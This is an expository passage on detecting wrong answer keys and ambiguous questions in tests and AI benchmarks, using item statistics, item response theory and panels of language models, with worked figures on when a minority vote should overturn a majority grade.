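Chance affects the index more in small panels. With 54 people in each group, an index of −0.22 would typically vary by about 0.08 if the test were repeated with similar people. With 10 in each group, it would vary by about 0.19, so a sound question could easily produce a negative value by chance.

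A question may also measure something different from the rest of the test. Truong and colleagues found an example in AIR-Bench, which tests the safety of AI models. One prompt asks in heavy slang for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" who schemes her way up the corporate ladder. "Bird" means a woman here, but some models wrote about an actual bird and scored better because their stories did not stereotype anybody.

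### Misconception tests in physics

Physics teachers have deliberately written questions that many students get wrong. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics whose wrong options express common misconceptions. In one question, a heavy truck collides with a small car. Many students think the truck exerts the larger force, but by Newton's third law the two forces are equal.

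If students are merely guessing, their wrong answers should be spread across the distractors. If they share a misconception, most should choose the same one. In 2001 the physics education researchers Lei Bao and Edward Redish introduced *concentration analysis* to measure this difference. For a question with *m* options and *N* students, of whom *n*₁ choose the first option, *n*₂ the second, and so on, the *concentration factor* is

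$$C=\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{m}-1}\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2+\cdots+n_m^2}}{N}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

The factor is 0 if students choose every option equally often and 1 if they all choose the same one. Squaring the count for each option gives popular options more influence, so the factor rises as the answers cluster.

According to *A computational model for the evolution of learning physical micro-contents* (2024), high concentration means that many students have learned the correct idea if the score is also high, but points to a misconception if the score is no better than guessing. The score also limits the possible values of the concentration factor. If 30% of students answer a four-option question correctly, the factor is about 0.01 when the wrong answers are evenly spread and 0.52 when they all fall on one distractor.

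Bao and Redish therefore defined a second measure, the *concentration deviation*, which applies the same formula only to the wrong answers. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) describes how they plotted it against the score to separate questions with one dominant misconception from those with several competing ones and those on which students were nearly guessing.

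In the example with 54 people in each group, the concentration deviation is 0.41 for the misconception question and 0.32 for the question with the wrong key. Both figures correctly indicate that one "wrong" answer is especially popular, but they don't show that this answer is right on the question with the wrong key. Concentration depends only on how many people chose each answer, while discrimination also takes account of which people chose it.

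This is not a serious problem in elementary mechanics, where physicists are confident in the answer key. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* points out that Bao and Redish could also rely on earlier interviews that catalogued students' misconceptions. A developer grading new questions in organic chemistry may have neither advantage. Without them, she can use concentration to identify a popular answer, but not to tell whether it is a misconception.

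### Wrong keys in AI benchmarks

Researchers measure AI models with *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions with answer keys. Checking these keys by hand is expensive. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked a subset of the questions, recorded the type of each error and looked for the original source where they could. The researchers called the result MMLU-Redux. They found enough errors to call for a corrected subset, and had difficulty repairing the questions automatically even with the error types labelled.

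A non-specialist can confirm some of the errors. Truong and colleagues cite an MMLU question about which of four terms is not a classic property of computer security. The answer key lists "availability", which is one of the three standard properties, along with confidentiality and integrity. The right answer is "correctness", so a model that answers correctly loses a mark.

An answer key can also contain a misconception. One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, is to find the price of a $20,000 car after three years if it loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year". The key's answer is $7,400, which comes from subtracting 21% of the original price each year. Truong and colleagues' reviewer thought the 21% should be taken off the remaining value each year, which gives about $9,861.

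Errors may be much more common in expert-level benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a very difficult benchmark created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the published literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

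These figures apply only to the chemistry and biology questions, about an eighth of the exam's 2,500. Published papers that contradict an answer key are strong evidence against it but not proof, since the papers could be wrong. Even so, the figures suggest that answer keys written by specialists can be unreliable. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

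The way the exam's creators selected questions probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. They wanted questions that the best AI models failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose that 3% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and that a model misses 95% of those but only 10% of the correctly keyed ones. If the creators keep only the questions the model misses, 23% of the questions in the finished exam will have wrong keys.

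*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar problem with pictures. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for AI models to classify, the five most accurate models each made between 42% and 48% of their errors on images that an audit had flagged as mislabelled. On a benchmark like this, a researcher who treated every error as a lack of ability would greatly underestimate the best models.

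Item discrimination helps little on a test that nearly every model fails, because too few answers match the key to allow a comparison. FutureHouse had to check the chemistry and biology questions against outside evidence.

### Flagging questions from models' answers

On benchmarks where models differ more, researchers can treat the models as test-takers. Truong and colleagues collected the answers of 40 to 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks. They measured how each question's results correlated with those on the other questions and sent the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark to reviewers. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a psychologist specializing in mathematics tests reviewed the mathematics questions, and a native speaker reviewed a benchmark of Thai exams. For several subjects, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

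On the benchmark with the best result, the reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. The rates on the other eight benchmarks were lower. All these rates cover only the most suspicious questions, so they don't estimate the share of faulty questions in a whole benchmark.

Many of the faults Truong and colleagues counted were ambiguous questions or errors by the automatic grading software, rather than wrong answer keys. On one GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 faulty, of which roughly 28 had grading errors, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong key. A developer looking for shared misconceptions should therefore not expect to find one in most flagged questions.

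Correcting such faults can still change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after an earlier group revised the benchmark. They recommend using the answers of 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training provide less independent evidence.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which response to a prompt is better, and the other three ask factual or mathematical questions. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted a curve that relates a model's ability *θ* to its chance of giving the keyed answer:

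$$P=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The chance approaches *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones. On a sound question, *d* should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always answer correctly.

To test a key, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0, then compared how well the two curves fit the answers. If the second fits better, stronger models choose the keyed answer less often. This is the same warning sign as a negative discrimination index, but the comparison takes account of every model's ability.

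They needed some way to check the flagged questions and could not have people review all of them, so they asked GPT-5.4 to judge each key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. The table gives the share of the 200 most suspicious questions with keys that GPT-5.4 judged wrong, for three ways of ranking the questions. It leaves out questions that GPT-5.4 considered matters of taste:

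| Ranking questions by | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two curves | 95.0% |
| How many of the ten strongest models reject the key | 91.5% |
| How many of all the models reject the key | 73.5% |

Counting all the rejections measures only how hard a question looks. Counting only the ten strongest models' rejections did much better, so most of the gain came from knowing which models were strong rather than from the curves. Among the 100 questions the curves ranked highest, the share with wrong keys fell from 98% with the full panel to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

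These rates are less certain than human-confirmed rates would be. GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, so it may share false beliefs with the strong models whose answers raised the suspicion. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel note that the other models may still share its biases.

Land and Bikel also found that one reward model, a type of model companies use to score other models' responses during training, may have learned the answer keys' mistakes. On flagged questions about which response is better, it gave the keyed answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. If many models on a panel had learned the same mistakes, the wrong keys would have looked correct.

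### What the flags miss

A method can miss most faulty questions even when a high share of those it flags are confirmed as faulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signals on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had already found faulty when checking them for MMLU-Redux. Each signal flagged between two and four of the nine. Nine is too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who checked only the questions flagged by one signal would have missed at least five.

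Unanimous answers cause a different problem, because they can't be used to compare strong and weak models. In Land and Bikel's data, every model except the reward models rejected the answer key on 27 questions, so they left these questions out of the curves and inspected them by hand.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions were difficult, needed an image or referred to an earlier question that the models could not see. Questions that nearly every model missed were therefore worth checking, but the answer key was usually not the cause.

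Expert-level questions are the hardest to judge from response records. GPQA Diamond is a graduate-level science benchmark that includes only questions two independent experts both answered correctly. Land and Bikel treated all of its answer keys as correct because people without specialist knowledge could not reliably check them. Their method flagged 6 of the 165 questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible distractor.

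The partly trained graders who all apply a simplified rule produce this pattern, but so does a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel conclude that response data cannot tell the two causes apart, and that a flagged question should go to a reviewer rather than have its key changed because of the flag.

A small check in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) supports that advice. After comparing models' answers with the key, researchers examined three GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same distractor twice.

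## Experiments with panels of language models

Language models make convenient graders, because a developer can collect fifteen verdicts on a question within minutes and ask each model to predict the others' verdicts. But companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so every model on the panel could learn a false belief common in that text.

### How often models make the same mistake

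*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) analyzed test results for 349 models from one collection and 71 from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time, probably because Meta built one on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though they have no publicly stated connection.

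More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Goel and colleagues (2025), that errors become more alike as models become more capable and their training more similar. This may be because strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so most of the questions they still miss have a tempting wrong answer.

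Chance explains less of the agreement between models on wrong answers when questions have many options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 160 questions, each with ten options, that all of them missed. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share choosing it was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, so on about two thirds of these questions more than half of the models chose the same wrong answer. Some of those answers may have been right, since errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

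Models also converge on the same wrong answers when questions are not multiple choice. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model to each of 128 problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up between 65% and 87% of its wrong answers, depending on the model. When several models missed a problem, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

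Shared facts cannot explain all of this agreement. The same researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet the correlation between some pairs of models' choices, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as high as 0.35. Cohen's kappa already corrects for a shared tendency to choose one letter, so these models must have responded similarly to particular strings.

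### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without internet access 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same distractor. If five models missed a question and picked among its three distractors at random, the most popular one would get about 56% of their choices on average.

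| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Average model right | 75% |
| Majority vote right | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) right | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If the models had erred independently, more than half of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped a developer who did not know which model to trust, though one who knew that Gemini was the strongest would have done better to use it alone. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too strong.

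Fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the high figure in the last row of the table is not evidence that an informed minority knew the answers. Manrique and colleagues write that no method can recover correct minority answers without an answer key, but the only such method they tested was majority vote.

Some shared errors had causes other than misconceptions. Of the ten questions that at most one model answered correctly, two asked about a government resolution that the models had not seen, and one depended on a court ruling issued after their training. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid. Another had a contradictory option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Better voting cannot correct errors caused by missing information or faulty questions.

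Using models from several companies may not make a panel much more diverse. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company. High accuracy explains some of the similarity, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions. How often two models agree on the questions they miss is a better guide to whether they provide different evidence.

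### Five voting rules without an answer key

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues made the most direct test of the surprisingly popular rule on language models. They asked five open models from the Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen families each question 25 times. Each model's answers formed a small crowd, and the five models together cast 125 votes per question. They also asked the models to rate their confidence and to estimate the percentage of language models that would answer yes.

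The researchers used questions with two possible answers: 100 factual questions from the BoolQ benchmark, 100 common-sense questions, 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They compared the majority vote, the single most confident answer, the confidence-weighted vote, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently more accurate than asking a model once.

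The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model's own crowd:

| Model | BoolQ: one answer | BoolQ: majority | BoolQ: surprisingly popular | Exam: one answer | Exam: majority | Exam: surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
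| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

The rule and the majority vote never differ by more than about five points. The samples are too small to exclude a modest benefit, since each voting rule's BoolQ figure is uncertain by roughly eight to ten points either way.

Repeated answers from a single model are also unlikely to contain an informed minority. The same trained model produces all 25, so the dissenting ones differ mostly by chance. Increasing the randomness of the answers changed the majority verdict in only 2.9% of cases. Suppose a model answers yes 24 times out of 25 (96%) and predicts that 80% of language models will say yes. Yes is then more popular than predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's answer whether or not it is right.

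Another problem was the wording of the prediction question. It had the models predict what "language models" in general would answer, but the votes came from one particular model or from five. In the 2017 experiments, people predicted the votes of their own group. If a panel is unusually strong or weak, an accurate prediction about language models in general can be wrong about the panel. A better test would tell each model which other models are on the panel.

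The models' predictions of the votes nevertheless followed the actual vote shares closely, while their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. Predicting votes well therefore did not make up for the lack of panel members who knew the answer. On the forecasts, where probably no model knew much, every method scored close to 50%.

The common-sense results look unreliable. One model was right 62.5% of the time when asked once, but its majority vote was right only 38.9% of the time. This could happen if its votes were almost evenly split on most questions, with the wrong answer slightly ahead, but a mistake in processing the answers seems more likely. Such narrow majorities should change easily when the answers become more random, and on this benchmark the majorities changed in only 1.5% of cases.

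### Reversing the rule on Humanity's Last Exam

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried an inverse rule on the 35 exam questions, which chooses whichever answer is *less* popular than predicted. It was right on 28 of them (80%). They conclude that surprisingly popular answers tended to be wrong on this benchmark.

An appendix to their paper contradicts this. According to the appendix, the models had an informed minority on Humanity's Last Exam, and the surprisingly popular rule brought large gains there. The table above supports the main text. On the exam, the rule beat the majority vote for only one of the five models, by about two questions, and did slightly worse for three.

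The 80% figure is also weak evidence about meta-predictions, because reversing almost any method would have worked on these questions. With two options, a method that is usually wrong becomes usually right when reversed. Reversing gpt-oss-120b's plain majority vote would have given 91% without any predictions, and reversing single answers would have given 72% to 90%.

The models did so badly because the exam's creators had kept questions that leading models failed, a practice called *adversarial filtering*. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the creators keep only the 300 it misses. A second model that repeats 90% of those mistakes will score 10% on the remaining questions, even though it could have scored 70% on the original 1,000.

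Reversing the second model's answers on the filtered set gives 90% accuracy, but only because the set's creators used the answer key to remove the questions that the first model got right. A developer without an answer key can't filter questions this way. On BoolQ, whose questions weren't selected for models to fail, reversing the surprisingly popular rule for each model would have given between 18% and 40% accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe the inverse rule as near chance on their other benchmarks, which fits the forecasts but not the BoolQ figures.

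Adversarial filtering also makes shared misconceptions look more common than they are in an ordinary set of questions. A fairer test would match the questions as Prelec and colleagues' trivia study did, so that reversing every majority answer would not improve accuracy.

### Predictions calculated from past agreement

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculated the predictions from how often the models had agreed on thousands of other questions, rather than asking the models to make them.

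They proposed two methods. One, called *optimal weight*, extends the log-odds weights to questions with any number of options. If a question has *K* options and model *i* is right with probability *x*<sub>i</sub>, its vote counts for

$$w_i=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.30. One that is right 40% of the time still has a positive weight, 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time. The method requires each model's accuracy, which the researchers estimated without an answer key. They either inferred it from how often the models agreed, much as Romney and colleagues did, or compared each model's answers with those chosen by their other method.

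That other method is *inverse surprising popularity*. To calculate a prediction for model *i* in the style of the original rule, one looks at another model's current answer and asks how often *i* has chosen each option when that model gave the same answer. The inverse method instead looks at the times when the other model gave an answer *different* from its current one. It then subtracts the predictions from the votes. The margin for option *s* in a panel of *N* models is

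$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i=s]\;-\;\sum_i\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\neq a_j}P(A_i=s\mid A_j=a)$$

The first sum counts the votes for *s*. In the second, *a*<sub>j</sub> is model *j*'s current answer, and *P* is how often model *i* has chosen *s* when model *j* chose *a*. The option with the largest margin wins.

The researchers shuffle the order of the options, so the letters have no fixed meaning. If the models ignore the order, *P* depends only on how often two models agree, and with two options the formula reduces to a vote weighted in proportion to each model's average rate of agreement with the others. The same algebra turns their version of the original rule into a vote weighted by disagreement.

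The original rule worked because people predicted others' votes using what they knew about the specific question, and neither version uses such knowledge. On the Philadelphia question, people expected many yes votes because they knew the city was famous. A record of how often two models agree contains nothing about Philadelphia, so it cannot be used to tell that this question is misleading.

Weighting by agreement can strengthen a misconception. In the earlier panel of five, two experts answered all ten questions correctly, while the other three graders gave the same wrong answers to six because they shared a false belief. On average, each expert agrees with the other panel members 55% of the time, while each of the other three graders does so 70% of the time. On the six misleading questions, the wrong answer therefore wins by 2.10 to 1.10 under the inverse rule, a larger share of the vote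 than in the original three-to-two result. Weighting by disagreement gives a tie.

But weighting by disagreement also gives extra influence to models that differ from the rest because they are weak. Ai and colleagues used four models to predict whether women would listen to a maternal-health message. When they replaced one Llama model with a weaker one, the majority vote's accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 84.8%, but the accuracy of their surprisingly popular rule fell from 84.6% to 72.1%.

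### Small gains, mostly from ties

The researchers also tested their methods on UltraFeedback, which asks which of two responses is better, and on a large collection of MMLU questions. Their strongest panel consisted of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4:

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | Maternal health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular, from past agreement | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
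| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Optimal weight, estimated accuracies | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The two new methods beat the majority vote by small margins that are unlikely to be due to chance, since each data set contains between 11,785 and 109,820 questions. Across 16 panels on each data set, inverse surprising popularity beat the majority vote in 46 of 48 comparisons.

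These gains probably came from breaking ties rather than overturning majorities. With four options, the inverse formula always gives a model between 0.89 and 1.33 votes, so one model can never outvote two that agree. With two options, one model cannot outvote three as long as each model agrees with the others at least half the time. When the models split two against two, a method that favours the stronger pair will do better than the majority vote, which picks at random.

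In a further test on MMLU, Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. At most two models could be right on each question, so the majority vote could be right only by luck, when two correct votes tied with two wrong ones. It scored 17.2%, which implies that about 34% of the questions were such ties.

Inverse surprising popularity scored 18.7% and optimal weight 24.8%. They could have reached these scores by answering 54% and 72% of the ties correctly, respectively, and getting every other question wrong. Optimal weight could let one very strong model outweigh two weak ones, but on four-option questions two models that are each 65% accurate outweigh one that is 91% accurate. So there is little sign that either method recovered answers supported by a true minority.

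On MMLU, optimal weight corrected 1,821 of the majority vote's errors but introduced 659 new ones. On UltraFeedback, it corrected 2,545 and introduced 1,727. Most of the new errors probably occurred in ties, where there is no majority to overturn, and so were not false reversals.

### What the theorem ranks

Ai and colleagues proved that inverse surprising popularity favours the correct answer by an average margin at least as large as the majority vote's, which is at least as large as the surprisingly popular rule's. The theorem does not rank the methods by how often they are right.

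Suppose four models are each 80% accurate and err independently on questions with two options, so any two agree 68% of the time. If three vote for one answer and the fourth votes against it, all three rules choose the majority's answer, with a margin of 1 under the majority rule, 1.36 under the inverse rule and 0.64 under the surprisingly popular rule.

The ranking did not always hold for accuracy either. On UltraFeedback, the surprisingly popular rule beat the majority vote with 15 of the 16 panels, while on MMLU it lost with all 16. Some of the weaker models tended to favour an option because of its position, first or second, which may explain the UltraFeedback result. If models overuse the letter A, the predicted vote for A that both rules calculate from past answers is high, which favours B in a tie.

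For shared misconceptions, the theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem. The theorem requires that models err independently once the correct answer is fixed, and that each does at least as well as guessing. A second version allows some questions to be difficult for all the models, but still assumes that on every question, each model is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. A question on which most models prefer the same wrong answer violates that assumption. Shuffling the options changes that answer's letter, but the models will still choose it. The theorem therefore doesn't show how either method will perform on the questions where a developer most needs help.

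### Panels with stronger models

Other researchers have tested panels that include more capable models, though not with the original surprisingly popular rule. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the probabilities of events listed on an online prediction market. He used 160 older questions with known outcomes to learn a weight for each model, then tested those weights on 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training had ended.

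The plain average of the models' forecasts had a squared error of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The best learned weights reduced the error to 0.241, which is clearly better than the plain average but only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the panel's forecast.

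Douven found that the weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on its accuracy, which would fit the idea that a panel needs models that make different mistakes. But the correlation between weight and independence was 0.48, just short of statistical significance with only 15 models. A simple formula using the difference between two models' forecasts did almost as well as the learned weights, with an error of 0.243. That formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so some of its advantage over the average probably comes from avoiding extreme forecasts.

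His data also show a danger in using seed questions with models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged 70% of the events settled before its training ended, but only 44% of the later ones. A developer who chose seed questions whose answers were public when a model was trained could mistake the model's memory for competence and give it too much weight.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, studied a task closer to grading AI answers. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, then compared the results with the marks given by university staff. All three models marked weak work higher than the staff did and strong work lower. GPT-5.4 did so even though its instructions warned against bunching marks in the middle.

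Because the models erred in the same direction, combining their marks did not remove the error. An average weighted toward the models with the best record at each university was no more accurate than the best single model there. But chance errors in the staff's marks could explain part of the pattern. An accurate model will seem generous on essays that staff happened to mark too low and harsh on those they marked too high. The models may therefore have compressed the scale less than the comparison suggests.

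Corsi and colleagues also tried what they call an exploratory variant of the surprisingly popular rule. Each model gave a probability for every possible mark, and the variant chose the mark with the highest average probability. It did not compare the models' marks with predictions of those marks, which is the step that lets the original rule favour a minority. If all three models assign the highest probability to a middling mark for an outstanding essay, this variant will choose a middling mark too.

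## When a grading panel should let a minority overturn the majority

Any method that can recover a correct minority answer can also overturn a correct majority. Before letting a minority overturn the majority, a developer needs a rough estimate of how often the majority is wrong, how many of those errors the method corrects, and how many correct verdicts it reverses.

### Counting gains and losses

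Suppose, for illustration, that a panel grades 1,000 AI answers as right or wrong, and the majority is wrong on 15% of them. Suppose also that a method such as the surprisingly popular rule corrects half of the wrong grades and reverses 5% of the correct ones. The method would then correct 75 of the 150 wrong grades and reverse 42.5 of the 850 correct ones, for a net gain of 32.5 correct grades.

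Let *m* be the share of grades on which the majority is wrong, *c* the share of those that the method corrects, and *f* the false-reversal rate, which is the share of correct majorities it overturns. The method breaks even when *cm* = *f*(1 − *m*), so the break-even false-reversal rate is

$$f^{*}=\frac{c\,m}{1-m}=\frac{0.5\times 0.15}{0.85}\approx 8.8\%$$

A method that corrects half of the majority's errors and reverses 5% of its correct grades improves accuracy only if the majority is wrong more than about 9% of the time. If the majority is wrong on only 5% of 1,000 grades, the method corrects 25 grades and spoils 47.5, a net loss of 22.5. To break even at that error rate, it could reverse only about 2.6% of the correct grades.

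Overturning is worthwhile if more than half of the majorities that the method would overturn are wrong. In the first example 64% of them are, and in the second only 34%.

A false-reversal rate of 5% may be optimistic. In the corrected results for the 2017 football season, the surprisingly popular rule corrected 47% of the majority's errors but reversed 23% of its correct picks. At those rates, the first example would have a net loss of about 125 correct grades. Football forecasts may be a poor guide to questions of fact, but a developer has no good reason to assume her false-reversal rate will be below 8.8%.

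The calculation also treats all wrong grades as equally bad. A developer who worries more about passing a wrong answer than failing a right one could let the minority overturn only passing grades.

### Sending disputed grades to a specialist

The developer could use the method only to flag grades for a specialist, instead of overturning the majority automatically. In the first example, the method flags 117.5 grades, of which 75 are wrong. A specialist who is right 95% of the time corrects about 71 of those and wrongly changes about two of the 42.5 correct grades. The net gain is about 69, more than twice the gain from overturning automatically, and requires about 118 reviews. When the majority is wrong on only 5% of the grades, the specialist reviews 72 or 73 grades for a net gain of about 21, whereas overturning automatically produces a net loss.

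Specialist review beats automatic overturning when the specialist is right more often than the flags are, which in the first example means more than 64% of the time.

Flagging doesn't correct the 75 wrong grades that the method misses. The specialist may also share the panel's misconception. If she is right on only half of the majority's real errors, but still on 95% of the false alarms, the gain falls to about 35, barely more than overturning would achieve without her.

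A developer might want to know how often her majority is wrong before choosing between the two. Checking a random sample of 200 grades would estimate that rate to within about five percentage points, just enough to distinguish 15% from the 9% break-even point. But reviewing every flagged grade would take the specialist less work.

### How often specialists are right

The best-known comparison of specialists and outsiders on expert-level questions comes from GPQA, a 2023 benchmark by David Rein and colleagues with 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions were given to people who held or were working towards PhDs in the relevant field, and to skilled people from outside it, who could search the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared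 with 25% for guessing, while the specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards.

Assuming outsiders guessed when they didn't know an answer, only about 12% of them knew it, equivalent to three people on a panel of 25. The right answer could still get the most votes if the other 22 guessed at random, but if a misconception drew them to the same wrong answer, only the three who knew the right one would vote for it.

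The specialists' scores suggest that 95% is a generous assumption. This table gives the net gain per 1,000 grades if the specialist is less accurate:

| | Majority wrong on 15% | Majority wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn automatically | +32.5 | −22.5 |
| Review, specialist right 95% of the time | +69.1 | +21.4 |
| Review, specialist right 74% of the time | +44.5 | +6.2 |
| Review, specialist right 65% of the time | +33.9 | −0.4 |

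At 65% accuracy, a specialist adds almost nothing to automatic overturning in the first column. In the second, the developer would do slightly better to keep the majority's grades. GPQA probably understates how well a specialist would grade AI answers, because choosing among four options is harder than marking one answer right or wrong, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

Models have since become very good at these questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported a top score of 95.45% on GPQA Diamond as of 1 September 2026 and has archived the benchmark. All 198 Diamond questions are ones the specialists answered correctly, so the score doesn't prove that models outperform specialists. But with scores this high, it is risky to assume that a specialist who disagrees with a strong model is right.

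How often specialists agree gives another rough check. If two specialists are each right with probability *s* and err independently, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². Two who are right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of questions.

In *InsClaimBench* (2026), pairs of claims experts who had the written rules in front of them agreed on about 91% of their judgments of insurance cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether reviewers' criticisms of research papers were correct. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals look for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, and pairs of them agreed on 81% of the passages both had judged. These rates imply accuracies of about 95%, 92% and 89%. The true figures could be lower, because specialists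 who share a misconception also agree when they are wrong.

### What expert reviews changed

Cecil and Freedman's study shows how often a dissenting grader can turn out to be right. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers first checked the chatbots' answers section by section. These graders agreed with each other on 77% of the 1,741 sections that made claims, but they agreed that there was an error in only six. GPT-5 then searched for errors too. Cecil and Freedman sent adjudicators 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. In 389 of these, only GPT-5 had reported an error.

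GPT-5 reported errors in 592 of the 834 sections, and the medical adjudicators confirmed 530 of the 592 (90%). On these figures, letting GPT-5 overturn the human graders would have corrected far more grades than it made wrong. But the adjudicators read GPT-5's comments before giving their final verdicts, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway them. Some adjudicators also counted faults such as bad citations, which the original graders did not have to check. Many of the missed errors were probably oversights in long passages of mostly correct text. A specialist can confirm an oversight more easily than an error caused by a false belief that the specialist may share.

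Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the 18% rises to 25%. A developer who adopted that standard for 1,000 such questions would have about 70 more to review.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger review of the same exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models tried each question eight times, before in-house experts made the final decision. Where a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed unchanged, 1,143 (46%) needed revision and 689 (28%) remained uncertain.

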